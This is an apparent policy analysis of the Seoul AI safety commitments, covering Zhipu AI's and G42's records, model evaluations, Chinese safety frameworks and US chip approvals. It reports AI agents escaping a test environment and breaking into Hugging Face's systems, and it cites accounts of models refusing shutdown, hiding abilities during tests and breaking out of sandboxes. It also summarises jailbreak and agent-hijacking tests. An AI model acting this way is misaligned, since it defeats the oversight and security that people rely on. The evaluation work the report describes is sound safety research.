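
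The model's resistance to misuse was mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests in CAISI's cyber test, all of which had a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when the testers added publicly known jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten longer tasks that involved developing an attack on a software flaw without an openly malicious purpose. Security researchers do similar work to find out how serious a flaw is, so a developer that blocked all of it would also block many legitimate users. However, someone with a malicious purpose could get the same help by not mentioning it.

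In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones, and in more detail. The test measured how willing a model was to answer and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. The result is therefore evidence of weaker safeguards, but it doesn't prove that GLM-5.2 could help someone make a weapon.

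GLM-5.2 did better against hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document, hoping that an AI agent will obey them instead of its user. Resistance to hijacking protects the model's users, while refusals protect other people from those users. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on each model, and none worked on GLM-5.2. It then used an automated system to develop attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones.

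The comparison with American models was slightly uneven because CAISI tested those models with their developers' additional filters switched on, but downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. Zhipu AI's own service may block more than the downloaded model does. The downloaded version is still the relevant one for assessing misuse, because a malicious user would have no reason to choose the filtered service. CAISI also points out that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist jailbreaks well.

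There is little sign that CAISI tried to make Zhipu AI look bad, though it might have had a motive because it belongs to the department that put the company on the Entity List. CAISI ranked GLM-5.2 first among open-weight models, gave the company credit for the model's resistance to hijacking, and described its own methods in enough detail for others to repeat much of the work.

The evaluation also shows how little Zhipu AI had disclosed. CAISI compared its findings with the developer's own results where it could, but Zhipu AI had published some results for general capabilities and none for cyber abilities, hijacking or safeguards. The best practices that signatories affirmed at Seoul include publicly reporting what a model can and cannot do, but outsiders had to rely on a foreign government for information in the last three areas.

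### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

In August 2026, Zhipu AI launched GLM-5.3 but delayed releasing its weights by about two weeks so that vetted security partners could test the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes the delay to the model's improved ability to find and exploit software flaws.

GLM-5.3 was a large improvement on GLM-5.2. In Zhipu AI's own tests, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, where a model has to turn known flaws into working attacks, it scored 54.4%, against 24.4% for GLM-5.2. The two American models were well ahead on that benchmark, at 78.0% and 76.5%. Zhipu AI's figures are probably about right, since CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same benchmark.

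To make the model better at finding security flaws, Zhipu AI added training tasks that rewarded it for finding them. This worked, but the model also became better at exploiting flaws than the company had intended. Zhipu AI seems to have noticed an unplanned and dangerous capability, told the public about it, and changed its release plans as a result, which is close to the behaviour the Seoul commitments were meant to produce.

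It falls short of the full commitment in several ways.

| What the pledge asks for | What Zhipu AI did with GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|
| Assess the risks before deployment | Arranged outside testing before releasing the weights, but after opening the model to paying users |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain them | Published benchmark scores, but no score or finding that would count as intolerable |
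| Say what will happen at a threshold, including not releasing the model | Announced a delay of about two weeks, with no stated condition for extending it |
| Explain how outsiders take part | Said that vetted security partners would test the model |

The lack of a stopping condition is the most serious gap. If a partner had found on the twelfth day that GLM-5.3 could reliably break into a widely used kind of hospital software, Zhipu AI might have postponed the release again, retrained the model, or warned the software's makers and released the weights anyway. Any of these would have been consistent with its announcement. A framework would have required it to decide in advance, when it had less money and publicity at stake, which findings would stop a release.

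Opening the paid service first is easier to defend, because a company can monitor customers on its own servers, block suspicious ones and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. It can do none of this once the weights are public, so it makes sense to take more care over releasing them. But this also means that Zhipu AI had only two weeks to act on what its partners found. OpenAI and Anthropic have put a more lasting restriction on the models that are best at exploiting software, requiring organisations to register before using them.

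At about the same time, Zhipu AI released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, and confirmed that it was Ox Alpha, an anonymous model already popular with users of public AI platforms. The article does not report any outside testing of Flash. A smaller model may well be less dangerous, but if Flash has much of the larger model's skill at cyberattacks, the delay achieved less than it seemed to.

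People also disagreed about how dangerous the full model was. On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with cyber skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to the launch page for GLM-5.3. OpenAI competes with Zhipu AI and sells access to closed models, so it benefits if customers and governments distrust open ones. OpenAI had a safety failure of its own a few weeks earlier, when agents it was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models.

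The article gives one reason to think the alarm was excessive. In July, the American and British testing institutes had examined Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choosing, on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 tasks with their safeguards off. But this is only mildly reassuring about GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% on the benchmark, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3.

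The article does not mention the Seoul commitments, and the timing suggests that the delay had other causes. Zhipu AI had signed more than two years earlier and had missed the deadline for its framework by eighteen months. As recently as that spring, it reported in its survey answers that it commissioned no independent tests before release. Then, over the summer, its model became much better at cyberattacks, during a public argument about whether anyone should release the weights of such models.

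The pledge might still have influenced Zhipu AI indirectly, for example by making its staff more familiar with the idea of testing before release, but there is no public evidence of this. If the company had seen the delay as a way of honouring its commitments, it could easily have said so, since signatories are expected under paragraph VII to publish how they are carrying out the pledge.

### The dispute over ZCode

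In September 2026 Zhipu AI faced a more ordinary safety problem when it apologised after a dispute over how ZCode, its AI coding tool, handled data, according to TechNode's *Zhipu open-sources ZCode after data dispute and plans no-retention controls for MaaS* (2026). Programmers can use ZCode on their desktop, in a browser or through a command line. Such a tool may have access to much of a company's private code, so customers have good reason to care what happens to that code.

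Zhipu AI said it had finished fixing the problem, and it published ZCode's source code on the code-sharing site GitHub. It also announced that customers who use its models through its online service would soon be able to apply to have their data not retained. For standard requests, the company said it would then use the customer's input and the model's reply only to handle that request, and would not store either.

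Publishing the code was a substantial remedy because independent programmers can now check what ZCode collects and where it sends it. They cannot check what happens on Zhipu AI's servers, so customers still depend on the company's promise about that. Patrick Wardle met the same limit when he examined ToTok.

The promise about retention has significant exceptions. It does not cover files that customers upload through a separate channel or requests they submit in large batches. Zhipu AI may also keep information for a limited period for legal, security or abuse-prevention reasons. Some of these exceptions are sensible, since a company that kept no records would struggle to notice someone using its models for cyberattacks. But the legal exception may worry foreign customers who do not want the Chinese authorities to see their data. TechNode does not report that any authority had asked for data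 from ZCode.

The Seoul commitments do not cover the ZCode complaint, but Zhipu AI's response to it indicates how the company reacts to pressure. Once the complaint threatened its relationship with paying customers, the company apologised, made changes and opened its code to inspection. No customer was likely to leave over a missing safety framework, and no government had threatened to penalise the company for lacking one.

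### Tang Jie's case for openness

In a July 2026 memo to staff, Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu AI and its chief scientist, wrote that frontier AI should stay broadly accessible and not be controlled by a select few. He argues that openness helps make AI safe because security comes from wide participation, sharing and oversight, not from technological barriers. Bloomberg saw the memo, and Popa (2026) summarises it in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*.

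CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 supports his argument. The American testers downloaded the model, ran it themselves and published what they found, including several things Zhipu AI had not disclosed. They did not need the company's permission, cooperation or service. Any university with enough computing power could do the same. With a closed model, outsiders usually depend on the developer for access, and the developer may set conditions on what they can test and publish.

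The main objection is that nobody can recall released weights, so although openness helps people find faults, it makes those faults harder to correct. If a researcher found a way to get dangerous biological advice from a GLM model that ran only on Zhipu AI's servers, the company could block the method for everyone, perhaps within hours. If the weights were public, the company could fix the next version, but anyone who had the old version could keep it, and people who wanted the dangerous advice would have the most reason to do so.

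How much this matters depends on the fault. If a model writes poor code or is easy to hijack, its users will want the improved version, and Tang's argument works well. If the fault lets a few people cause great harm, everyone else upgrading does little to help. Cyberattacks are somewhere in between, because defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws in their own software. But they have to do so before attackers exploit those flaws, and many organisations are slow to make repairs.

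Tang might reply that closed models are dangerous too, since developers can lose control of them, as OpenAI did with its agents. He might also fear what a few powerful companies or governments would do if only they had frontier AI. Both points are serious, and the objection about recall does not address the second. But both are at least as good a reason to have several independent developers as to release every model's weights.

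Tang's position suits his company, whose models reach far more people because they are free to download, but it may suit his government less. Popa notes that Tang wrote the memo shortly after Reuters reported that Chinese officials were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced open models. The memo may have been partly an attempt to protect Zhipu AI's business model, though Tang may also sincerely believe the argument.

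A month later, the company held back GLM-5.3's weights for testing, and so accepted that openness sometimes has to be delayed. Tang could say this was the oversight he had in mind. If so, the same reasoning applies to Zhipu AI's safety work. Outsiders can oversee a developer much better if they know which risks it tests for, what it found and which results would stop a release. Publishing this information would be far less risky than publishing the weights of a model that is good at cyberattacks, and the company agreed to do so at Seoul.

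## Did admitting the two firms spread safety practices?

Zhipu AI's missing framework does not settle whether the hosts were right to admit the company, because they also hoped to influence firms and governments that had not signed. This wider effect, called norm widening, occurs only if others adopt the practice because more firms joined the agreement, not for reasons of their own. G42's framework is a separate benefit because it shows an effect of signing on G42 itself.

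Four tests help to judge whether norm widening has happened. Each is harder to pass than the one before.

1. Other companies sign.
2. Other companies publish safety frameworks.
3. Other companies change how they build, test or release models.
4. Governments adopt the practice, in guidance or in law.

The Seoul commitments have done fairly well on the first two tests, and on the fourth in Europe and parts of the United States. Little of that success seems to be due to G42 or Zhipu AI. The best case that admitting the two firms had an effect is in China, where the industry copied much of the Seoul text within seven months but left out the most demanding part.

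### The case for inclusion

Supporters argue first that severe risks cross borders. South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong Ho, said in the UK government's announcement that no country or company could ensure AI safety alone. Singer warned in January 2025 that a Chinese model might become powerful enough to cause harm worldwide. He noted that an early DeepSeek model was easy to jailbreak and had reportedly given a user a recipe for methamphetamine. The premise that severe risks cross borders is hard to dispute, especially for open-weight models.

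The second premise is that a pledge without Chinese or Gulf developers leaves gaps. If Anthropic holds back a dangerous model but a rival elsewhere releases an equally dangerous one, the public is not much safer. Yi Zeng, one of the Chinese experts who welcomed the pledge, wanted companies' thresholds to be "interoperable" for roughly this reason.

The premise is sound, but the actual signatories don't fit it well. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent did not join, so most of the gap in Chinese coverage remained. Supporters said much less about the Gulf. In METR's view, G42 had still not deployed a frontier model by the end of 2025, so leaving it out would have created no immediate gap. The argument was stronger for the Technology Innovation Institute, which had promised to open-source its language models.

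The third premise is that people can cite a company's signature when it fails to keep its commitments. Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, said the commitments "hold frontier AI developers accountable". Critics have since used them this way. The Future of Life Institute records whether each company in its index signed at Seoul and whether it then published a framework. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a 2025 commentary, points out that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the pledge, a criticism that doesn't apply to DeepSeek because it never signed.

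A safety engineer at Zhipu AI could also remind managers of what the company had promised. Someone may have done this, but there is no public report of it, and by June 2026 neither insiders nor critics had persuaded the company to publish a safety framework.

Even if all three premises are true, inclusion helps only if companies act differently once they or their peers have signed. Supporters mostly assumed that companies would.

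### Who else signed?

Two of the four companies that joined in February 2025, MiniMax and 01.AI, were Chinese. According to MLex, MiniMax makes language models and character-based chatbots, with backing from Alibaba and Tencent. Kai-Fu Lee, a former Google and Microsoft executive, founded 01.AI, which specialises in open-source models.

Zhipu AI's example may have made it easier for the two later Chinese signatories to join. It had been a signatory for almost nine months, and Beijing had not visibly objected. Its recent addition to the Entity List did not deter them either. But the pledge's creators had approached Chinese companies even before Seoul, and the coming Paris summit gave those companies a new reason to sign. Neither MLex nor Singer reports why these two did.

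No other Gulf company signed after G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, and the list of signatories had not grown again by June 2026. Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose models are among the most widely used in China, had still not signed.

### Who published a framework?

METR's list of published policies, as it stood in December 2025, gives the fullest count.

| Home country | Signatories | Published a framework | Had not published one |
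|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 | IBM, Inflection AI |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | 1 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| China | 3 | 0 | Zhipu AI, MiniMax, 01.AI |
| South Korea, Canada and France | 4 | 2 | Samsung Electronics, Mistral AI |
| All | 20 | 12 | 8 |

Two of the eight had done part of the work. METR notes that IBM had summarised its existing AI governance but had not set out a framework for severe risks, and that Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

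The signatories' reputations in May 2024 were a poor guide to which of them would fail to publish. G42 faced the most serious surveillance allegations but published on time. IBM, Inflection AI and Mistral AI did not publish, though they faced no comparable allegations.

Nationality looks like a better predictor, but the groups are very small. If the eight defaulters had been picked at random from the twenty signatories, all three Chinese companies would have been among them about one time in twenty. That is suggestive, but a single framework from MiniMax would weaken the pattern. MiniMax and 01.AI signed only three days before the Paris summit opened, so they could hardly have met the original deadline. Ten months later, neither had published a framework, while Nvidia and Magic, which joined on the same day, both had.

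The Paris summit deadline seems to have prompted willing companies to publish their frameworks, but once it had passed, the rest had little reason to hurry. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve. METR had already counted twelve in March, so most of the increase came around the time of the summit. METR's total did not rise between March and December.

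The Future of Life Institute checked seven of the twenty signatories again in June 2026 and found no change. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had frameworks, while Zhipu AI and Mistral did not.

Counting frameworks also overstates how far signatories have kept the pledge, because some frameworks lack things it asks for. According to METR's comparison, nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting deployment, and eight do both. So fewer than half of the signatories had published these two central elements of the Seoul text. G42 is one of the eight, but there is no sign that any other company wrote a framework because G42 had.

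### China's own industry commitments

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a domestic pledge called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, announced the pledge. Zhipu AI was the only one of the seventeen that had also signed the Seoul commitments.

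Singer compared the two texts and found similar promises and sometimes identical language. Both include:

- red-teaming to find severe threats;
- openness about what models can and cannot do;
- internal structures responsible for safety;
- research on the risks of large models;
- the use of frontier AI to help solve global problems.

He concludes that the Seoul commitments probably inspired the Chinese pledge directly. That seems right, because two groups working separately would be unlikely to choose the same wording.

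However, the Chinese pledge does not focus on red lines and what a company will do if a model crosses one, as the Seoul commitments do. Singer suggests that Beijing wanted to encourage AI after its damaging crackdown on technology companies, and that red lines might have looked too restrictive. The Chinese text goes further than the Seoul text in other areas. Its promises on data and infrastructure security are more detailed, and it has a specific line on open-source projects. The drafters seem to have kept what suited Chinese policy and dropped the part most likely to stop a product.

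There were also domestic reasons for a pledge. The alliance of AI companies that led the effort takes guidance from the same ministry. It had drawn up an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, and its recommendations later formed the basis of Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company might therefore sign mainly to stay close to its regulators and influence the next set of rules. Singer also describes a habit of launching a Chinese version of an international idea to give it Chinese roots. For example, Beijing announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration.

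So Seoul probably shaped the wording, while domestic politics explains much of why the pledge existed and who signed it. The effect of Zhipu AI's signature is less clear. Anyone could read the Seoul text online, and the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) records that Chinese officials, academics and leading companies attended the summit in person, so the idea could have reached China without any Chinese company signing. A Chinese signatory may have made a British and South Korean text easier to borrow from, but nobody involved appears to have said so.

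The alliance's members renewed the pledge in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek did not take part, according to AI Frontiers. Its absence weakens the claim that the norm was spreading, since DeepSeek had been the most prominent new signatory in the first round.

The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism* (2026) reports that some people in the Chinese industry reject the comparison with Western promises altogether. They say Chinese companies reduce risks in their own way and outsiders should not judge them by Western standards. They have a point about the second test, because a company can be careful without publishing a framework. The third test, changes in practice, is fairer to Chinese companies.

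### Has practice changed in China?

The clearest change is in testing. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, along with an analysis of Chinese and foreign models. AI Frontiers calls this a significant step forward for a country that had done little testing for risks such as deception by models or help with weapons of mass destruction. The researchers used Inspect, the testing software of Britain's AI Security Institute.

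The laboratory has continued this work. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models, including Zhipu AI's GLM-4.7, MiniMax-M2.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tests covered cyberattacks, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. For cyberattacks, the researchers gave the models security puzzles and 32 simulated environments to break into. The models solved many of the easy and moderate puzzles but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering.

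This looks more like the practice set out in the Seoul commitments than anything the Chinese signatories have published about themselves. But the influence seems to have come mainly through research. Liu and colleagues cite Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and METR, and also draw on a Chinese idea about balancing safety with capability, the "AI-45° Law". Researchers can borrow methods or software whether or not a company in their country has signed the commitments. The laboratory is not a signatory, and its tests of GLM-4.7 do not show that Zhipu AI changed what it does before a release.

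The academy behind the industry pledge has also begun testing models. In July 2025 it released safety evaluations of fifteen models, including four from Zhipu AI, and rated nine of the fifteen medium risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Most of its published results do not name the models, so customers cannot use them to choose a safer model, and weak results do not embarrass the developers.

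There are also signs of change inside companies. In autumn 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* covered ByteDance's new safety department, efforts to curb cyber misuse of Moonshot's model Kimi, and Zhipu AI's staged release of GLM-5.3. ByteDance and Moonshot never signed the Seoul commitments. If signatories and non-signatories became more careful at about the same time, the causes are more likely to be ones they share, such as models becoming much better at hacking and regulators noticing this.

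### Beijing's safety framework

China's national AI Safety Governance Framework is the main evidence that its government has accepted concerns like those raised at Seoul. The standards committee TC260, which works under the country's internet regulator, has issued a new version every September since 2024. The first came four months after the Seoul summit, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* found that it included substantial discussion of frontier risks.

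Version 2.0, from 2025, gave more space to weapons and loss of control. It also added material on criminals adapting open-source models, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). The drafters recommended removing sensitive weapons data from training material and building in "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. Alibaba and Huawei were among the contributors.

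TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has replaced that version. It covers reports of models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities during tests, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems. TC260 also acknowledges that users may remove an open model's safeguards and that developers cannot repair every copy, which is the main objection to Tang Jie's case for openness. Its list of risks includes foreign export controls, such as those on Entity List companies, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software.

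The framework's concerns overlap with those of the Seoul commitments, but it is unclear how much of this comes from Seoul. *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the release notice from the state news agency Xinhua, presents the first two versions as carrying out China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which is seven months older than the Seoul commitments. This is weak evidence about where the concerns began, because governments like to claim ideas as their own. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests a bureaucratic explanation too, that the internet regulator uses the yearly updates to keep its influence while it holds back from new binding laws.

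Sheehan and Singer think version 2.0 was mainly for a domestic audience. TC260 released it at a Chinese cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations the following week, and the first version had already led to technical standards in China. If so, the document is better evidence of what Chinese officials believe, because they were not just saying it to please foreigners. It is also weaker evidence that a foreign summit persuaded them.

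TC260's scheme also differs from the Seoul commitments, which let companies choose their own thresholds. The grade of a risk depends on how intelligent a system is, where people use it and on what scale, and the grade determines the countermeasures. Regulators can adapt the scheme to their own industries. It may prove stricter than the Seoul commitments if it becomes binding, as Chinese standards sometimes do. For now it is guidance, and TC260 still calls promoting AI innovation the first priority.

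A closer parallel to the Seoul commitments is the founding document of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutions that launched alongside the Paris summit in February 2025. The document calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. Both the setting and the wording make it plausible that the summits influenced it. But AI Frontiers found that the association had no dedicated staff or budget and worked mainly on international engagement. The United States added one of its members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, to the Entity List in March 2025, which probably made some of that engagement harder.

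Some Chinese institutions rank these dangers lower than the national framework might suggest. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank treated loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

### Laws in Europe and the United States

The idea of a published safety framework has spread most in places that were already receptive to it. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and to describe how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one the model has not yet reached. The Future of Life Institute also lists legislation in New York and Illinois.

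At Seoul, Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, said the pledge would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Something like this has happened in California, where the law now requires the companies it covers to publish a framework, a much stronger result than a signed pledge.

G42 and Zhipu AI seem to deserve little credit for the spread of safety practices. METR proposed this kind of policy in 2023, and the first company began using one that September, eight months before Seoul. California legislators could have studied the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind even if no company outside the West had signed the pledge. A longer and more varied list of signatories may have helped them argue that the practice was already normal worldwide, but that is a small contribution.

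The new rules have not visibly drawn in Chinese companies either. Zhipu AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had taken no public position on the European code by June 2026. Mistral had signed it but still had not published a framework.

### The weakening promise to pause

As more companies published frameworks, the companies that began the practice were changing what they promised in them. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a red line. Some had made pausing conditional on what competitors do. In Anthropic's case, the reviewers objected to version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026. METR's *Published company policies* lists four later versions.

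These changes are hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise to stop, which in AGORA's copy has no exception for when a competitor carries on. Signatories may revise their approach as the science develops, but that does not cover revisions made because of a rival's release schedule.

If a company's threshold measures added risk, its limit rises whenever a rival releases a more dangerous model, so the least careful developer ends up setting the standard for everyone. This is so even though the company might be right that a particular model adds little further risk once a competitor has released an equally dangerous one.

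Frameworks have become more complete in some respects, even though the promise to stop has weakened. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged the company's April 2026 update an improvement overall, partly because of a higher security standard, but criticised its thin section on governance and its reliance on internal judgement. The Future of Life Institute also credited Google DeepMind with covering more risks, including manipulation and the use of models inside the company.

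Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. According to the institute, all this support is conditional on several companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping at once on identical terms that others could verify. No company offered to go first, and the proposals did not define what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

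This makes the case for including Chinese developers stronger than it was in 2024. If American companies will pause only when Chinese ones do, a shared agreement is more valuable. But the Seoul pledge includes no way to verify that anyone has stopped, and Zhipu AI, its longest-standing Chinese member, has not said publicly what would make it stop. If Zhipu wrote its first framework now and copied the American leaders, it would probably promise less than it did at Seoul.

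## Did signing improve either firm's reputation?

Signing does not seem to have improved either firm's reputation much. G42 has advertised its signature, but its two largest gains have other explanations. Microsoft invested in the company before the Seoul summit, and the US officials who later let it buy advanced chips gave reasons unrelated to the pledge. Zhipu AI's standing in Washington got worse after it signed. The pledge may have helped a little with other audiences, such as foreign customers or AI safety researchers, but there is hardly any public evidence of what they think.

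### What counts as reputation laundering?

Much of the writing on reputation laundering is about kleptocrats, meaning rulers and officials who use their power to steal. *The Rise of Kleptocracy*, by Cooley, Heathershaw and Sharman, describes how they use networks abroad to disguise the movement of their money and improve their reputations. Chatham House, a London research institute, adds that a "clean" new image can hide money laundering while giving the launderers influence in Western democracies. The idea applies to G42 and Zhipu AI only in the sense that a respectable association can make people overlook bad conduct, and using it here does not accuse either firm of theft.

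For a company, reputation laundering has four conditions:

1. Something the company did, or is alleged to have done, has damaged its reputation.
2. The company becomes associated with a respectable institution or group.
3. Some audience trusts the company more because of the association.
4. The company has not made a matching change in the conduct people complained about.

Suppose a company that sells spyware joins a United Nations working group on children's safety online. If nobody thinks better of it, it has gained only publicity. If people trust it more because it has stopped selling spyware, it has earned their trust. If people trust it more but it still sells spyware, it has laundered its reputation.

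The change a firm makes has to address the complaint against it. An excellent policy on biological weapons, for example, would not answer an allegation of spying on dissidents. The hosts of a summit could launder a firm's reputation without anyone having planned it, so intent is not one of the conditions.

The National Endowment for Democracy's *The Magic Wand of Reputation* (2022) notes that kleptocrats want links with "only the most distinguished and renowned institutions", such as leading universities and think tanks, rather than just any publicity. A pledge announced by two governments and signed by Google, Microsoft and OpenAI would provide that kind of link.

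### Has anyone made the charge?

No prominent critic seems to have publicly accused either firm of using the Seoul commitments to launder its reputation. John Heathershaw, a kleptocracy researcher, says in the University of Exeter's *Strategies of kleptocrats and their enablers are becoming increasingly sophisticated, experts warn* that kleptocrats "forge new relationships with major global institutions" to whitewash themselves, but he was describing kleptocrats in general.

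G42's critics in Washington have focused on matters other than its safety commitments. When the Commerce Department loosened the company's access to chips in July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objected that the department had acted "despite reported concerns about the diversion of sensitive technology to China". She also criticised the financial links between G42's chairman and President Trump's family. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) quotes her statement, which does not mention the Seoul commitments.

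The lack of accusations counts only slightly in the firms' favour, because few people outside AI policy followed the pledge closely and G42's critics had more serious concerns than its signature on a voluntary document.

### How G42 used its signature

G42 met the first two conditions on the day it signed. Its reputation had suffered from its chief executive's past at DarkMatter, from ToTok and from its Chinese partnerships, and the pledge associated it with well-respected companies. G42's chief technology officer, Kiril Evtimov, said in the UK government's press release that the company was proud to join "this coalition of companies dedicated to advancing AI safely and responsibly". G42 had not yet published a safety framework, so he was relying mostly on the company's membership and its promises.

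Other signatories wrote in the same style. Amazon, for instance, was "proud to endorse" the commitments. Evtimov's statement is therefore ordinary corporate publicity, and it would be unfair to call it a sign of laundering without saying the same of Amazon's.

The release also included an endorsement from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. The month before, Microsoft had announced that Smith would join G42's board. He wrote about Microsoft's own work on AI safety and did not mention G42, and the British government did not mention the connection.

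G42 gave the pledge more publicity in February 2025. Its press release on its safety framework began with the Seoul commitments and said the company was also committed to the Bletchley Declaration, which only governments had signed. G42 named METR and SaferAI as experts who had helped, listed Microsoft, NVIDIA, AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm as partners, and described itself as a leader in AI governance. The Emirati state news agency's version, published by Aletihad, repeated much of the wording.

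G42 had some basis for saying this. It had kept the central promise of the pledge by publishing the framework on time, and it launched a public ranking, the X-Risks Leaderboard, that compares the risks of AI models in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. However, the release did not address surveillance, so it offered no reassurance to readers worried about Presight's sales to police forces.

In its October 2025 transparency report, G42 devoted a case study to the pledge, calling it a "landmark initiative" and describing how the company had presented its framework at the Paris summit. The same chapter covers G42's work with the World Economic Forum and UNESCO. G42 evidently thinks the pledge helps show that it belongs in international discussions of AI policy.

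G42 has therefore used the pledge to seek trust. It is much harder to tell whether anyone trusted it more as a result. METR and SaferAI were willing to work with the company after it signed, which may reflect some trust, but both want more companies to write safety frameworks, so they had reason to help any signatory that asked.

### The Microsoft deal came first

In mid-April 2024, about five weeks before the Seoul summit, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 in return for a minority stake and a board seat for its president, Brad Smith. The pledge could have caused the deal only if Microsoft knew that G42 was going to sign and cared about it, and nothing suggests that.

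G42 badly needed the association. Confino's *‘We cannot work with both sides’* (2023) reports that the Biden administration had flagged the company as a national security risk because of its Chinese ties. Microsoft's investment in G42 helped at once. The Circuit's *Microsoft to invest $1.5 billion in Abu Dhabi’s G42* (2024) described it as "lending credibility" to the UAE's ambition to become a leading technology hub.

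The deal also came with obligations. Microsoft (2024) said that it and G42 had made a binding agreement on developing AI securely and responsibly, which they developed in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Microsoft (2025) said that this Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement requires both companies to meet or exceed US standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and checks on customers. Microsoft consulted members of Congress from both parties about the draft and changed it in response to their suggestions.

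A cautious official or business partner would have had much better reason to trust G42 because of its agreement with Microsoft than because of the Seoul commitments, which are not binding and have no comparable rules about customers.

Microsoft also had commercial motives. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the company wanted to lead in the cloud infrastructure that runs AI models around the world. Microsoft executives told CSIS that G42's plan for a large data centre in Kenya was pivotal because it opened a way into developing countries. G42's executives said they had been looking for a partnership and had not originally sought Microsoft's money.

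Microsoft's backing may even have made G42 a more acceptable signatory. The British and South Korean governments have not explained why they chose G42, but by May 2024 they could point to a major American company that had examined the firm and bought a stake in it.

### What reasons did Washington give?

G42 needed advanced AI chips for the huge data centres it planned, and it could not get large numbers of them without American permission. The US government made its decisions on chips after Seoul, so the pledge could in principle have influenced them.

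| Date | What the US government allowed | Stated reasons and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Microsoft could ship chips to the UAE, eventually equal to 21,500 Nvidia A100s | Conditions on cybersecurity and national security |
| September 2025 | Microsoft could ship chips equal to another 60,400 A100s | Stricter technology safeguards |
| 19 November 2025 | G42 could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, a much newer Nvidia chip | American dominance in AI and the US–UAE partnership, with security and reporting requirements |
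| 10 July 2026 | G42 and its subsidiary Core42 could receive advanced chips without a licence until 6 April 2027 | Military cooperation, trade, investment and the UAE's export controls |

Microsoft supplied the figures and explanations for its own licences. The November approval was the first of these decisions to name G42 as the buyer. The US Commerce Department said in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that the sale would promote American leadership in AI, and that the department would monitor whether G42 met its security and reporting requirements. The November date comes from Pietsch (2025), *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*.

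The July 2026 rule went much further, and officials explained it more fully. In the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security cited decades of cooperation against Iran, the UAE's role in the US-Israeli strikes that began in February 2026, and Emirati investment in the United States worth more than $1 trillion. It also praised the UAE's controls on sensitive exports. The bureau's shorter *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) gave similar reasons. None of these American statements mentions the Seoul commitments or G42's safety framework.

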